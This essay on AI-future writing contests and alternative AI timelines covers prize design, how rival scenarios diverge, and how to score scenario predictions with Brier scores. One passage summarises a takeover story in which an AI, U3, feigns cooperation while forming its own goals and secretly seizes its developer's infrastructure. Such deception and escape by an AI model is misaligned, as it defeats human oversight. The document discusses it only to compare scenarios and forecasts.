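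Kokotajlo, who would publish *AI 2027* three years later, had no objection to requiring a good ending, but he worried that entrants would reach it by making the problem easier, for example by assuming that AI improves slowly or is easy to control. He compared this to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. Their stories would feature a less infectious virus and more effective masks, and a government that planned around them would choose the wrong policies, because it cannot make a virus less infectious. He suggested telling entrants to begin with a realistic situation and then describe actions that improve it, however difficult.

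The organiser agreed that good outcomes were more interesting when they came from people's actions than from luck, and said the Institute would consider changing the rules to emphasise this. One finalist later admitted making the adoption of better government institutions look effortless, but was surprised by how gloomy many other entries were about large companies and the climate. According to this finalist, many entrants didn't seem to realise that making AI safe was difficult. This gives some support to Kokotajlo's criticism, although the entrants may simply have known little about the problem. A paragraph of background in the rules would have helped in either case.

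### Paying for changed minds

Two other contests asked for arguments instead of stories. They are useful precedents for a call for timelines because both tried to reward entries for influencing somebody's beliefs.

Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, offered up to $1.5 million for an analysis that changed the mind of the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. They published the probabilities they wanted people to challenge:

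| Claim | Starting probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |
| Catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI comes by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |

To move a judge from a probability of 20% to 45%, an essay has to raise the odds from 0.25 to about 0.82. That takes evidence about 3.3 times as likely to exist if AGI arrives by 2043 as if it doesn't. Moving the judge from 20% to 75% takes evidence 12 times as likely. Few essays contain evidence that strong on a question people have already argued about for years.

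When a sponsor pays for changes to its probability estimates, entrants know exactly what it cares about, and Beckstead and colleagues argued that large changes would have clearer consequences for their grants. But an essay showing that an estimate of 20% is correct wouldn't change it, and one that persuades the judges of something false could win a large prize. The fund partly addressed the first problem by offering $200,000 for an analysis that became the standard reference on a question, whether or not it changed the probability.

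The starting probabilities were Beckstead's own, so entrants knew whose mind they had to change. They also had to trust people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI to admit that this had been a mistake. The fund therefore arranged for a panel of superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) to review some of the entries and award extra prizes to any that the fund had wrongly passed over. The panel would see only entries that other people had nominated or voted for heavily, which gave well-connected authors a better chance of being reviewed.

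FTX went bankrupt within weeks, so none of this received a proper test. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that payment now seemed very unlikely. Anyone who runs a call should set the prize money aside before announcing it.

Open Philanthropy (2023), another large funder, revived the idea with $225,000 for six essays, partly so that people who had already begun writing for the Future Fund would share their work. It asked about the probability of AGI by 2043 and of a catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. It kept its judges anonymous so that entrants could not tailor their essays to one judge's beliefs, but it published the range of their estimates, about 10% to 45% on the first question and about 5% to 50% on the second. An essay that argued well for 25% could therefore raise one judge's estimate and lower another's, and both changes would count in its favour.

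Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* had judges score each essay out of ten on how much it changed their beliefs, weighted at 67%, and out of ten on how well it clarified the concepts involved, weighted at 33%. An essay with scores of 9 and 4 would get 7.35, ahead of one with 5 and 10, which would get 6.65. The second essay might be more useful to other researchers, but the weights fit a contest meant to correct the sponsor's beliefs.

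The 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest received 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, wrote that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners. Judging by their titles, at least four of the six winning essays argued that AI was less dangerous or further away than many people in the field feared, so the judges evidently did not require entrants to agree with them. They may even have favored essays they disagreed with, because an essay that confirmed their views was unlikely to change them.

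At the same time, Open Philanthropy gave $75,000, more than any prize in the contest, to the Forecasting Research Institute for a report on a tournament in which participants tried to persuade each other about existential risks. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the funder's views on AI, but nobody had entered the report in the contest. A call for timelines could also set aside some money for good work that appears elsewhere, and it could invite replies to the entries. Someone who wrote a rebuttal to a winning essay hadn't thought to enter it in the contest and later regretted that.

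### Calls in 2026

More recent contests have tended to ask for hopeful or creative work. Existential Hope ran a worldbuilding challenge that closed on 30 June 2026, with $5,000 for the best world and five prizes of $1,000 for categories such as the best institution. Anyone aged 16 or over could enter after taking a free 90-minute online course, and the organisers promised to put every submission in a public gallery. The course makes the contest accessible to people with no background in AI, but entrants who have all just learned to imagine the future in the same way may create similar worlds.

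The Center for AI Safety's *Express interest for our upcoming fiction competition* invites writers to register for a contest about plausible near-term futures. The Center says it is considering prizes of up to $25,000, editing help, and publication on its platform AI Frontiers. These would not replace the bounty for *AI 2027*, because a writer can win a fiction prize without disputing a forecast.

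### Choosing the rules

An organiser first has to decide how much of the future to fix. If all the entries begin with the same events and diverge at the same point, readers can see which decision caused which difference. Fixed premises also help newcomers, who can write about schools without first forming an opinion about chip supply. But authors who reject the premises will stay away or spend their time getting around them. In the discussion of the Future of Life Institute's contest, Kokotajlo asked another reader whether an entry could satisfy the rules by having an all-powerful AGI release technology slowly at people's request and leave some decisions to national governments, which would technically have preserved the balance of power. A compromise is to fix the present and the definitions but let authors choose the branch point, provided they name the first event in the published scenario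 that they disagree with.

Judges should score plausibility and desirability separately. If they give one mark for a "plausible and aspirational" future, a story's appeal can make up for its implausibility. In a call for best-guess timelines, desirability shouldn't count at all. Some organisers have a reason to reward it, since people who only read about disasters may find it hard to say what they want from AI. These organisers could follow Kokotajlo's advice and ask for a plausible starting point, then judge whether the actions in the story would lead to the better ending.

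The choice between a bounty and a ranked prize determines who bears the risk. With a bounty, an author's chance of payment doesn't depend on how many other people enter, but the organiser could owe $100,000 if forty scenarios deserve $2,500 each. A ranked prize fixes the organiser's budget but leaves authors unsure whether they will be paid. Open Philanthropy's prizes averaged $1,667 per entry, which is a lot for an essay, but 129 of the 135 entries won nothing. An organiser can also change the number of winners after reading the entries. Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* explains that the organiser had planned to choose one winner in each of three categories but named twelve because he liked the essays so much.

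A sponsor that judges its own contest knows which entries would change its plans, which outsiders may not, but it also has an interest in the answer. Open Philanthropy's rules excluded entries that damaged the sponsor's reputation. This is a common legal precaution, but it is awkward in a contest that invited people to explain why the sponsor was wrong. Outside judges help if their beliefs also differ from the sponsor's. For timelines, a useful panel might include one person who expects rapid progress, one who doesn't, and one who knows how governments make decisions.

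Requiring numbers makes vague stories harder to write. A full timeline in the Future of Life Institute's contest contained at least 46 events and 23 pieces of data. But an author can easily write "GDP rises by 25%" without working it out, and checking 23 such figures in each of 150 entries would take weeks. A few numbers that the plot depends on are more useful than one for every year. Sources let a judge check the starting facts, but a rule like Open Philanthropy's, which required entrants to engage critically with the academic literature, could exclude a nurse or a procurement officer who knows from experience how slowly an institution adopts software.

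Open Philanthropy took a permanent right to use and edit every entry and the ideas in it, including entries that won nothing. The Future Fund asked only its winners for a licence, which was non-exclusive, so they could still publish their work elsewhere. An organiser who wants other people to build on the entries could ask the finalists for a Creative Commons attribution licence, which lets anyone reuse a text if they credit its author. Organisers should not publish every entry, since a detailed scenario might explain how to steal an AI model or make a biological weapon. The Future Fund had a private form for such entries.

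Organisers disagree about AI-written entries. Open Philanthropy barred them in 2023. Keep The Future Human, an advocacy project, allows AI in its contest but asks entrants to rate their use from 0 (not even a spellchecker) to 10 (entirely AI-generated). The right rule depends on the call's purpose. A future that existing scenarios omit is useful whether a person or an AI thought of it, but organisers learn little from a generated scenario about where informed people disagree, and it doesn't help them find new authors. A ban is also hard to enforce and mostly affects people who are honest about using AI. The practical danger is that AI makes entries so easy to produce that organisers receive too many to read. If 2,000 arrived, reading each for ten minutes would take 333 hours. Limiting each person to one entry and having a short conversation with each finalist would reduce this problem without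 anyone having to guess how a text was written.

### When officials write and citizens respond

In the UK's public engagement on AI, officials write the scenarios and citizens react to them. This avoids a weakness of open calls, which get entries only from people who have heard of them and have many spare hours. Organisers of public engagement can choose participants of different ages, occupations and regions, who need only an afternoon to take part. Citizens are also the right people to ask whether a future is desirable. For example, they could say whether they would accept the job losses in the UK's Transformation Economy scenario in return for better services.

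But people can only react to the scenarios they receive. A hospital porter might think it quite likely that most organisations will refuse to use very capable AI, but the UK's set doesn't include that future, so the porter would have to interrupt the discussion to mention it. Organisers can ask participants what is missing before asking what they prefer. The two methods also work well in sequence, with a call producing the scenarios and a group of citizens then discussing the best of them.

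### A sample call with a $25,000 budget

For example, an organiser could run a call to find plausible futures for the next three years that planners have overlooked. The organiser would first publish a one-page list of the futures that *AI 2027* and the UK's five scenarios already cover. Anyone could then send a two-page outline naming the branch point and the main causes of what follows. Staff would read the outlines and invite 20 people to write full scenarios of up to 5,000 words.

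| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Six awards of $2,500 | $15,000 |
| A fee of $250 for each of the 20 finalists | $5,000 |
| Two outside judges per scenario, for two hours each at $50 an hour | $4,000 |
| Editing and publication | $1,000 |
| **Total** | **$25,000** |

With six awards for 20 finalists, each finalist has a 30% chance of winning on average. If a scenario takes 100 hours, a 30% chance of $2,500 is worth $750, or $7.50 an hour. The fee raises this to $10 an hour, which is poor pay for skilled work, so the call will mainly attract people who would enjoy writing a scenario anyway or hope it will help their careers.

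Without the outlines, the pay would be far worse. If 150 people wrote full scenarios for the same six awards, each would have a 4% chance of winning and could expect $100, or $1 an hour, and together they would work 15,000 hours. With outlines that take five hours each, the total is 2,750 hours: 750 for the 150 outlines and 2,000 for the finalists' full scenarios. The organiser also has 20 long texts to judge instead of 150. But some good scenarios look dull in outline because their strength is in the details.

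Two of the six awards, and six of the 20 places in the final, are for neglected futures. The organiser names a few in advance: highly capable but little-used AI, very capable but reasonably secure AI (a scenario the UK dropped in 2026), and the government takeover that the reader of *AI 2040* described. Entrants may propose others if they can show that no well-known scenario covers them. Reserving awards could reward weak entries for being unusual, so a scenario can't win anything unless it scores at least 5 out of 10 for its causes. If too few reach that mark, the money goes to the other finalists.

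Judges work separately, don't see the authors' names, and give each scenario up to ten points on five questions:

| Question | Weight |
|---|---|
| Does each important event have a believable cause, and do people follow their incentives or have a reason not to? | 35% |
| Would this future change a decision that existing scenarios would not? | 25% |
| Does the scenario include at least five dated claims that someone could check? | 15% |
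| Do the starting facts and main estimates have evidence behind them? | 15% |
| Is it clearly written? | 10% |

The weights matter most when a good writer competes with a good analyst. Suppose one scenario gets 10 points for writing and 4 for causes, another gets 4 for writing and 8 for causes, and both get 5 on everything else. The second wins by 5.95 to 5.15. If the judges gave writing 35% and causes 10%, the first would win by 6.65 to 4.95. In this call, the first scenario would not win anything, because 4 points for causes is below the minimum.

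Entrants may use AI if they describe how, and each finalist answers questions about the scenario in a 20-minute call. All entrants keep their copyright, and only those whose outlines succeed give the organiser a non-exclusive right to publish. The organiser loses nothing by limiting the licence this way, and it removes a reason not to enter.

### How calls fail

Entrants have a reason to write what the judges already believe. Keep The Future Human openly asks entrants to explain how their work engages with the project's core ideas, which is reasonable for advocacy but would ruin a call for omitted futures. Flattery is harder to spot when the rules don't ask for it. The organiser can record the date each outline gives for some milestone, such as an automated coder, and check whether the winners' dates are closer to the judges' own forecasts than the other entrants' are. With only six winners,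 though, even strong agreement may be chance. If 60% of all entrants agree with the judges, there is a 23% chance that at least five of six winners chosen at random would too. If only 30% agree, the chance is about 1%, so an organiser who sees that result should look at the scores again.

A narrow pool of authors can cause the same uniformity even if nobody flatters the judges. In a discussion of Open Philanthropy's contest, Schukraft shared a participant's concern about groupthink in like-minded communities. The Future Fund expected a winning essay to attract praise and reach its staff through people they trusted, so a stranger would have needed luck as well as a good argument. Entries from a narrow pool tend to cite the same few works, use the same jargon and branch at the same event. An organiser can ask entrants how they heard about the call and publish the answers. If nearly all name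 the same two forums, advertising the next call through trade unions, engineering societies and foreign universities may help more than raising the prizes.

Judges can also reward good prose when they mean to reward good reasoning. A well-written scene makes an event easier to imagine, and readers may then think it more likely. The organiser can test for this by having someone reduce each final scenario to a list of events, dates and causes, and asking a judge who hasn't read the originals to rank the lists. If the winners do much worse in the second ranking, the writing probably influenced the result. The test is unfair to scenarios whose argument depends on details the list leaves out, so the organiser should use it only as a reason to reconsider a decision.

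Finally, an organiser may announce the winners and never use their work. The Future of Life Institute hoped its contest would inspire policy, and noted that several of its policy initiatives had begun at a worldbuilding event in 2019, so entries can have practical effects. But a busy organisation can easily forget them after the publicity ends. Before the sample call opens, the organiser should name a staff member who will reply publicly to each winning scenario within three months. The reply should identify a forecast or plan the organisation changed because of the scenario, or explain why it changed nothing. If nobody can point to any change a year later, then before spending another $25,000 the organiser should find out whether the entries were poor or nobody read them.

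## Reading and comparing alternative timelines

Two timelines with very different endings may disagree about a single event that happens years earlier. A reader can find that event in four steps:

1. List the dated milestones of both timelines side by side.
2. Find the first branch point, where the two stories stop being compatible.
3. Name the assumption that sends each story its own way.
4. Look for an early observation that would be likely in one timeline and unlikely in the other.

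Readers can compare AI 2027 with Yitzi's *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, in which several shocks slow AI down. Yitzi calls this scenario semi-plausible and does not claim it is the most likely future.

| Period | AI 2027 | Yitzi's timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Unreliable AI agents reach the market | A trade war sinks AI companies' shares |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds the largest data centres ever | Most AI companies have closed or are close to ruin |
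| Early 2026 | AI makes algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast | America loses most of its supply of Taiwanese chips |
| Late 2026 | The stock market has risen 30% in a year | China invades Taiwan, and engineers at the chipmaker TSMC destroy their own factory |
| Early 2027 | AI codes better than any human, and research goes 4 times as fast | DeepCent's best model matches a talented AI researcher, and research goes 3 times as fast |
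| Late 2027 | Superintelligence arrives | Progress slows to a crawl for lack of chips |

The first branch point is the slump of mid-2025. Yitzi assumes that a trade war would scare investors away from AI, which readers could check against AI companies' income. That income was growing about fourfold a year by the end of 2025, so this part of the timeline didn't happen.

The rest could still happen later, since China could also invade Taiwan during a boom. AI 2027 shares the assumption that makes an invasion so damaging. In its account of August 2027, TSMC still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips, and Chinese hawks urge action against the island. The two stories differ over whether China acts. To judge how much that matters, readers can watch how quickly other countries learn to make advanced chips.

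The table casts doubt on Yitzi's description of the divergence as "primarily political, not technical". In early 2027 the research speed-up is 4 in AI 2027 and 3 in Yitzi's timeline. By September it has reached 50 in AI 2027 but is still 3 in Yitzi's timeline. The chip shortage explains part of this gap, and an assumption about copies explains the rest. In AI 2027, OpenBrain runs hundreds of thousands of copies of its model as a research workforce. In Yitzi's story, copies of DeepCent's model think too much alike, so thousands of them are worth about ten very fast colleagues. One commenter called this assumption very questionable and thought a lot depended on it. An AI company could test it now by checking whether a hundred copies find many more useful ideas than ten do.

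A commenter writing on behalf of the AI 2027 team ranked Yitzi's entry first among the few received, but said it fell short of the standard for the bounty, mainly because it stops in 2027. The story's own figures support this complaint. New chip factories would take more than four years to build, opening around 2031. But researchers in the story think they can make AI up to 100 times more efficient, and the cost of computing halves during 2027. If it kept halving every year, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing at the end of 2030 as at the start of 2027. A model that already matches talented researchers could improve a lot during this supposed AI winter. Another commenter expected both countries to reach poorly controlled AI by 2030 or earlier, with no chance to slow down and reassess.

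### Three shocks at 30% each

AI Futures Project replied to Yitzi with the example of a market crash, a Taiwan war and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. These figures are only an illustration. If the three shocks are independent, the possibilities are:

| Shocks that occur | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7³ | 34.3% |
| Exactly one | 3 × 0.3 × 0.7² | 44.1% |
| Exactly two | 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 | 18.9% |
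| All three | 0.3³ | 2.7% |

An author can reasonably leave out all three shocks, because a future with none of them, at 34.3%, is more likely than any particular alternative, such as a crash alone, at 14.7%. But the chance of at least one shock is about 66%, so a planner who prepares only for the future without shocks will probably be surprised.

Yitzi's version, which includes all three shocks, has a 2.7% chance on these assumptions. Three short timelines with one shock each have a combined chance of 44.1%, so they would better suit an organiser who wanted to cover the likely disruptions.

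The shocks are probably not independent, though. In Yitzi's story, the trade war causes the slump and also cuts America off from Taiwanese chips, after which American politicians care less about defending the island. Suppose a severe trade war has a 25% chance, and each shock has a 75% chance if it happens and a 15% chance otherwise. The overall chance of each shock is still 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.15, or 30%. But the chance of all three is now 0.25 × 0.75³ + 0.75 × 0.15³, or 10.8%, four times as high as before. The chance of at least one falls to 54%, because the shocks now tend to happen together or not at all.

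One shock can also make another less likely. If a war united the public behind its government, unrest would be less likely in years with a war. If each shock still had a 30% chance overall, the chance of at least one would then be higher than 66%.

### Other rivals to AI 2027

Some timelines keep all but one of AI 2027's premises. In the three-way race scenario that AI Futures Project published in 2026, OpenBrain's two American rivals are only one month behind, which makes a safety pause much harder. If OpenBrain paused for six weeks to investigate a suspicious model, it could fall to third place, so it would not risk pausing without an agreement with both rivals.

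Other timelines were written before AI 2027. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) begins in early 2025 with models that can operate a computer. Their successor, U3, improves itself through repeated training and automates its developer's research. Staff worry that they cannot follow its reasoning, but the company is under too much commercial and geopolitical pressure to act on this. U3 seems cooperative while it develops its own goals, and it secretly takes control of the company's infrastructure once it is superintelligent. *A History of the Future*, by the blogger L Rudolf L, follows events to 2040. It describes an extremely slow AI takeoff and assumes that researchers solve the problem of making AI share human goals.

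AI Pathways, a project of the non-profit Foresight Institute, describes two possible futures for 2035. In the Tool AI future, people build powerful systems for particular purposes and hold back from building general-purpose agents that act on their own. The d/acc future is named after "defensive acceleration", a term from Vitalik Buterin, who also wrote *My response to AI 2027*. In this future, many groups have capable AI and put much of their effort into defences such as secure software and early detection of epidemics.

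| Timeline | Main difference from AI 2027 | Assumption behind it | Early observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way race | Two American rivals are one month behind | Companies copy or match each other's advances quickly | The lead keeps changing hands |
| Clymer | The takeover comes sooner | Self-improving training works almost at once | One company hands most of its research to AI by late 2026 |
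| *A History of the Future* | Decades-long change, and safe AI | Automated research speeds up little, and alignment is solvable in time | Research gains level off soon after AI automates coding |
| Tool AI | Nobody builds general autonomous agents | Companies and governments can agree to hold back, and make rivals comply | Buyers and regulators favour narrow systems over agents |
| d/acc | Power stays dispersed | Defence can keep up with attack | Defenders fix software flaws faster than attackers exploit them |

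The last two have to explain why nobody defects, a question that hardly arises in the others. A company that ignored the Tool AI consensus could sell an agent that does a whole job while its competitors sold software that helps with part of one. The story becomes believable if it includes something that removes this advantage, such as insurers that refuse to cover agents or a law that makes developers pay for what their agents do. The d/acc future has a different weakness, which is that defenders have to protect every hospital and water company, including those with no money for it, while attackers need to find only one that is unprepared.

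Comparing calendar years can exaggerate a disagreement. Max Harms, in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), expects people to lose control of the Earth mostly in 2028 instead of late 2027, and says the difference hardly matters. He's right about the overall course of events. Measuring time from a shared milestone is more useful. In AI 2027, a superhuman AI researcher arrives five months after the superhuman coder, and superintelligence arrives nine months after the coder. Moving the coder from 2027 to 2030 while keeping those gaps gives governments three more years to prepare, but no more time to react once the acceleration begins. A timeline that keeps the coder in 2027 but stretches the nine months to ten years differs much more, because it gives governments years to react.

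Authors also mean different things by their dates. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one, which means there is about a one-in-five chance that events move at least as quickly. L Rudolf L describes what he thinks will happen. Taylor Gordon Lunt, who considers AI 2027 "way off", wrote a list of predictions in *My AI Predictions for 2027* rather than a rival story, mostly to put them on record before the date arrived. Readers can easily compare such a list with another timeline's milestones, but they have to work out for themselves where the two futures diverge.

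A disagreement about one branch point can cause dozens of others. When AI Futures Project invited bets on its scenario, most of the offers depended on whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028, so it asked instead for bets conditional on one happening. Readers can compare timelines in the same way. Two people who disagree about the explosion may still agree that China would steal the first automated coder, and a security agency can act on that agreement before the larger dispute is settled.

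### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

The best-known alternative to AI 2027 is an essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argue that better methods come first, then useful products, then adoption by people and organisations, and that different things limit the speed of each stage. Factories needed about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubt that greater intelligence always brings much greater power. For example, they predict that AI won't be much better than teams of trained people at forecasting elections, because so much depends on chance.

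Most of this could be true and the intelligence explosion in AI 2027 could still happen. The scenario's crucial year takes place inside one company, OpenBrain, before AI has spread through society. OpenBrain doesn't have to persuade a hospital or a regulator to use its coding agents, because the people who build them are also their first users. Slow adoption by banks in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about whether AI will automate AI research in 2027.

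The host of AI Explained told AI Futures Project that an 80% success rate would be shockingly unreliable for work that AI does without supervision. At that rate, a system given 50 tasks a day would fail at ten of them. That may be acceptable in software research, where tests can catch many failures and the system can try again, but nobody can undo a failed surgery or an accidental military strike. The host also expected gaps in AI's abilities where specialist companies own the necessary data, because they know its value and would ration it. This would slow down AI in those industries more than in AI research, where the developer owns the data.

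The argument about adoption also applies to AI 2027's account of 2028, after superintelligence. America and China create special economic zones, where AI plans the work and governments waive most regulations. By the end of that year the factories make a million robots a month. To support this speed, AI Futures Project points out that countries turned car factories into aircraft factories during the Second World War, and that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in under a year. But a car factory depends on thousands of suppliers, and its cars do not build the next factory. Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits would apply in full unless governments removed them as quickly as the scenario assumes. Even in AI 2027, the American drug regulator is still very slow compared with the superintelligence that invents the drugs.

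The timelines diverge on two questions. The first is whether AI greatly accelerates research inside a company. METR found in November that it had done so at Anthropic, which favours AI 2027, though the measured speed-up was far smaller than those in the scenario's later months. The second is whether the results then spread through the economy in months or in decades, which no observation from 2026 can settle.

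In November 2025, members of both teams published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet. They also thought AI would soon master most existing benchmarks but might keep failing at mundane tasks. They agreed that strong AGI might not arrive this decade.

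The two teams agreed on more policy questions than readers would expect from the titles of their works. Both said that nobody has solved alignment and that AI should not make important decisions or control critical systems. They supported transparency, audits and reporting by AI companies, and wanted governments to get better at tracking what the industry does. They thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

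This leaves a narrower dispute than the one readers had followed for seven months. The two teams expect similar things before strong AGI, so another year of slow adoption can't prove either right. They still disagree about how likely strong AGI is in the next few years, but a government unsure about this can already carry out the measures both teams support. Both teams could be wrong about these measures, but their agreement shows that the measures don't depend on accepting AI 2027's dates.

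### Why counting endings is misleading

If six of ten collected timelines end in an AI takeover, that proportion reflects what people chose to write, not the chance of a takeover. Disasters make exciting stories, and prizes for hopeful stories encourage people to write hopeful ones. Clymer set out to describe a takeover, so he had chosen the ending in advance. The Future of Life Institute's contest ruled out a global catastrophe, so its entries are not evidence that the world is safe.

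The timelines are not independent either. AI 2027's two endings and the three-way race all begin in nearly the same world, so a mistake about 2026 would weaken all three. The writers often know one another's work. AI Futures Project thanks David Abecassis for early ideas and feedback on AI 2027, and he then wrote an alternative branch to it.

A collection of timelines is more useful if the reader groups them by assumption. Five stories in which copies of an AI make a good research workforce all depend on that claim, so the reader can estimate its probability once and then ask what would follow if it were false. One timeline that nobody else has thought of may add more than ten new versions of the race between America and China.

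### Futures that these timelines neglect

The most obvious gap is a year-by-year account of AI as a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an argument, not a timeline, so planners have to imagine what a hospital or a tax office would look like in 2032. The Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario comes close, but in it AI spreads slowly because the technology stalls. The missing scenario is one in which AI keeps improving but most organisations still take fifteen years to make good use of it.

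An American election is another branch point and, unlike most, has a known date. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the Vice President trails badly in March 2028 but wins easily in November, after the treaty with China. His opponent argues that Congress should control the AI systems instead of an unelected committee. A story in which the opponent wins would have to show whether the committee gives up its power and whether China trusts the new government to keep the treaty. The committee also votes to keep the election fair. If a few members had voted differently, a small group could have used obedient AI to stay in office, a danger that doesn't require misaligned AI.

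Countries other than America and China rarely affect the plot. In AI 2027, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, but the race continues. Yitzi gives the European Union one sentence, in which it promises to release a competitive AI "any year now". Europe does better in the Plateau scenario, where it builds on open-source models as American investment dries up. Smaller countries in these stories never use the power they already have. The Netherlands, for instance, has the only company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the Dutch government could block their export to any country that refused inspections of its data centres.

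Medium-sized disasters are also rare in these timelines. In AI 2027's race ending, the attacks people feared never happen, and then nearly everyone dies. The Centre's Diplomacy scenario does include a major incident, after which countries slow AI development. An incident could just as easily speed it up, if each government blamed the other's AI and decided that it needed a better one. A timeline that began with an accident of disputed origin would test emergency plans that the existing stories don't, including how investigators from two hostile countries would share evidence.

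## Turning a scenario into predictions that can be scored

Readers of a long timeline tend to remember the details that came true. A fair test needs a list of predictions that somebody wrote down before knowing the results. Making and using such a list takes six steps:

1. Extract every claim about the future from the text.
2. Separate the claims that the story depends on from decoration.
3. Write resolution criteria for the claims worth testing.
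4. Give each claim a probability.
5. Choose a few indicators that will show early which way events are going.
6. Score the forecasts as their dates pass.

### Extracting claims

One sentence can contain several claims. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo wrote that the biggest AI models of 2023 would have about half a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), cost hundreds of millions of dollars, take a year to train and use up a significant fraction of Nvidia's chips. Any of these claims could be right while the others are wrong, so each needs its own entry on the list.

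A language model can help find the predictions in a scenario. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reader who graded Kokotajlo's story also asked OpenAI's o3-mini to list its predictions. The model listed 29, of which the grader considered 23 valid, including two the grader had missed. It also merged separate claims, made up dates and skipped some passages. Newer models would probably do better, but a person should still check the list against the text.

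You can test whether the story depends on a claim by supposing the claim is false and asking what would happen next. In AI 2027's account of mid-2025, advertisements show AI agents ordering a burrito through a delivery app. If the agents had booked flights instead, nothing later in the story would change. But if AI had not sped up OpenBrain's research, there would be no Agent-4 in September 2027 and no committee meeting about it. A company's valuation causes little in the story, but it's easy to look up and gives some idea of how much investors expect from AI.

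### From a vague sentence to a question

For late 2026, AI 2027 has the mainstream narrative about AI changing from "maybe the hype will blow over" to "guess this is the next big thing". In April 2025 a forecaster could have replaced this vague sentence with a question:

> In a poll of at least 1,000 American adults in November 2026, will more than half choose "AI will change the economy at least as much as the internet did" over "most of the excitement about AI will fade", after fewer than half chose it in the same poll in April 2025?

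The April poll is necessary because the sentence describes a change. The forecaster has to pay for both polls and should state that the question is void if the second one doesn't take place. The new question is narrower than the original sentence, since "mainstream narrative" could also mean what newspapers or investors think. A forecaster who cares about investors should write a second question instead of broadening this one.

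Claims with numbers can be ambiguous too. AI Futures Project predicted that 4% of people would name AI in Gallup's 2027 poll. Gallup runs this poll more than once a year, so a scorable version of the prediction has to specify a month or an average. It also has to state whether 3% would count as correct.

*As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans*, a question about coding ability on the play-money market Manifold, shows the problem with making these decisions late. After trading had started, one trader worried that the question could resolve as "yes" even if AI couldn't do a programmer's whole job. The reply was that AI would have to replace any human developer in all technical work except AI research. The trader agreed with this standard but pointed out that the resolution criteria had implied a different one. The clarification therefore changed the bet for anyone who had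 already bet on the easier version.

Some claims are precise, but outsiders cannot check them. As part of its definition of a superhuman coder, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) requires that a company be able to run 30 copies for each of its human research engineers on 5% of its computing budget. Only the company knows its budget and how much computing each copy needs. For such claims, a forecaster can name a judge, require an outside audit, or choose a less exact public measure.

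### Probabilities and the Brier score

A best-guess scenario gives one outcome for each event, so somebody has to supply the probabilities. Several people should estimate them separately and then combine their answers. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, 86% of the winning automated forecasters in an autumn 2025 tournament also combined several forecasts.

The Brier score measures how far the probabilities were from what happened. Each outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared difference between these outcomes and the forecast probabilities, written as numbers between 0 and 1. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

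Here are two claims from AI 2027 about 2025, with invented probabilities:

| Claim | Happened? | Careful forecaster | Squared error | Reader who trusts the story | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion by the end of the year | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 100% | 0 |
| A model scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-year | No | 40% | 0.16 | 100% | 1 |
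| **Brier score** | | | **0.125** | | **0.5** |

The trusting reader was right about one of the two claims but still scored worse than someone who answered 50% to both. Scoring a scenario's events as if its authors had been certain of them would therefore be unfair.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The forecaster can change only the second term, which is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

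But small differences in skill take many questions to detect. Suppose every event on a list has a 70% chance, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. Their expected scores are 0.21 and 0.22. Luck affects each result so much that this gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions. A list of 20 questions is therefore too short to separate two good forecasters, though it can expose an overconfident one.

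### Conditional questions and question clusters

A conditional question asks what will happen if a particular branch occurs. The AI Futures Project asked for bets of this kind about an intelligence explosion. A forecaster can combine the answers with a separate estimate of how likely the branch is.

Suppose a security agency gives an intelligence explosion a 30% chance. It thinks a foreign government would steal a leading company's model in 60% of the futures with an explosion and 20% of those without one. The overall chance of a theft is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 32%. If a theft occurs, the chance of an explosion rises to (0.3 × 0.6) ÷ 0.32, or 56%. This doesn't mean that the theft would cause an explosion, since spies may simply be more interested in a company that is close to one.

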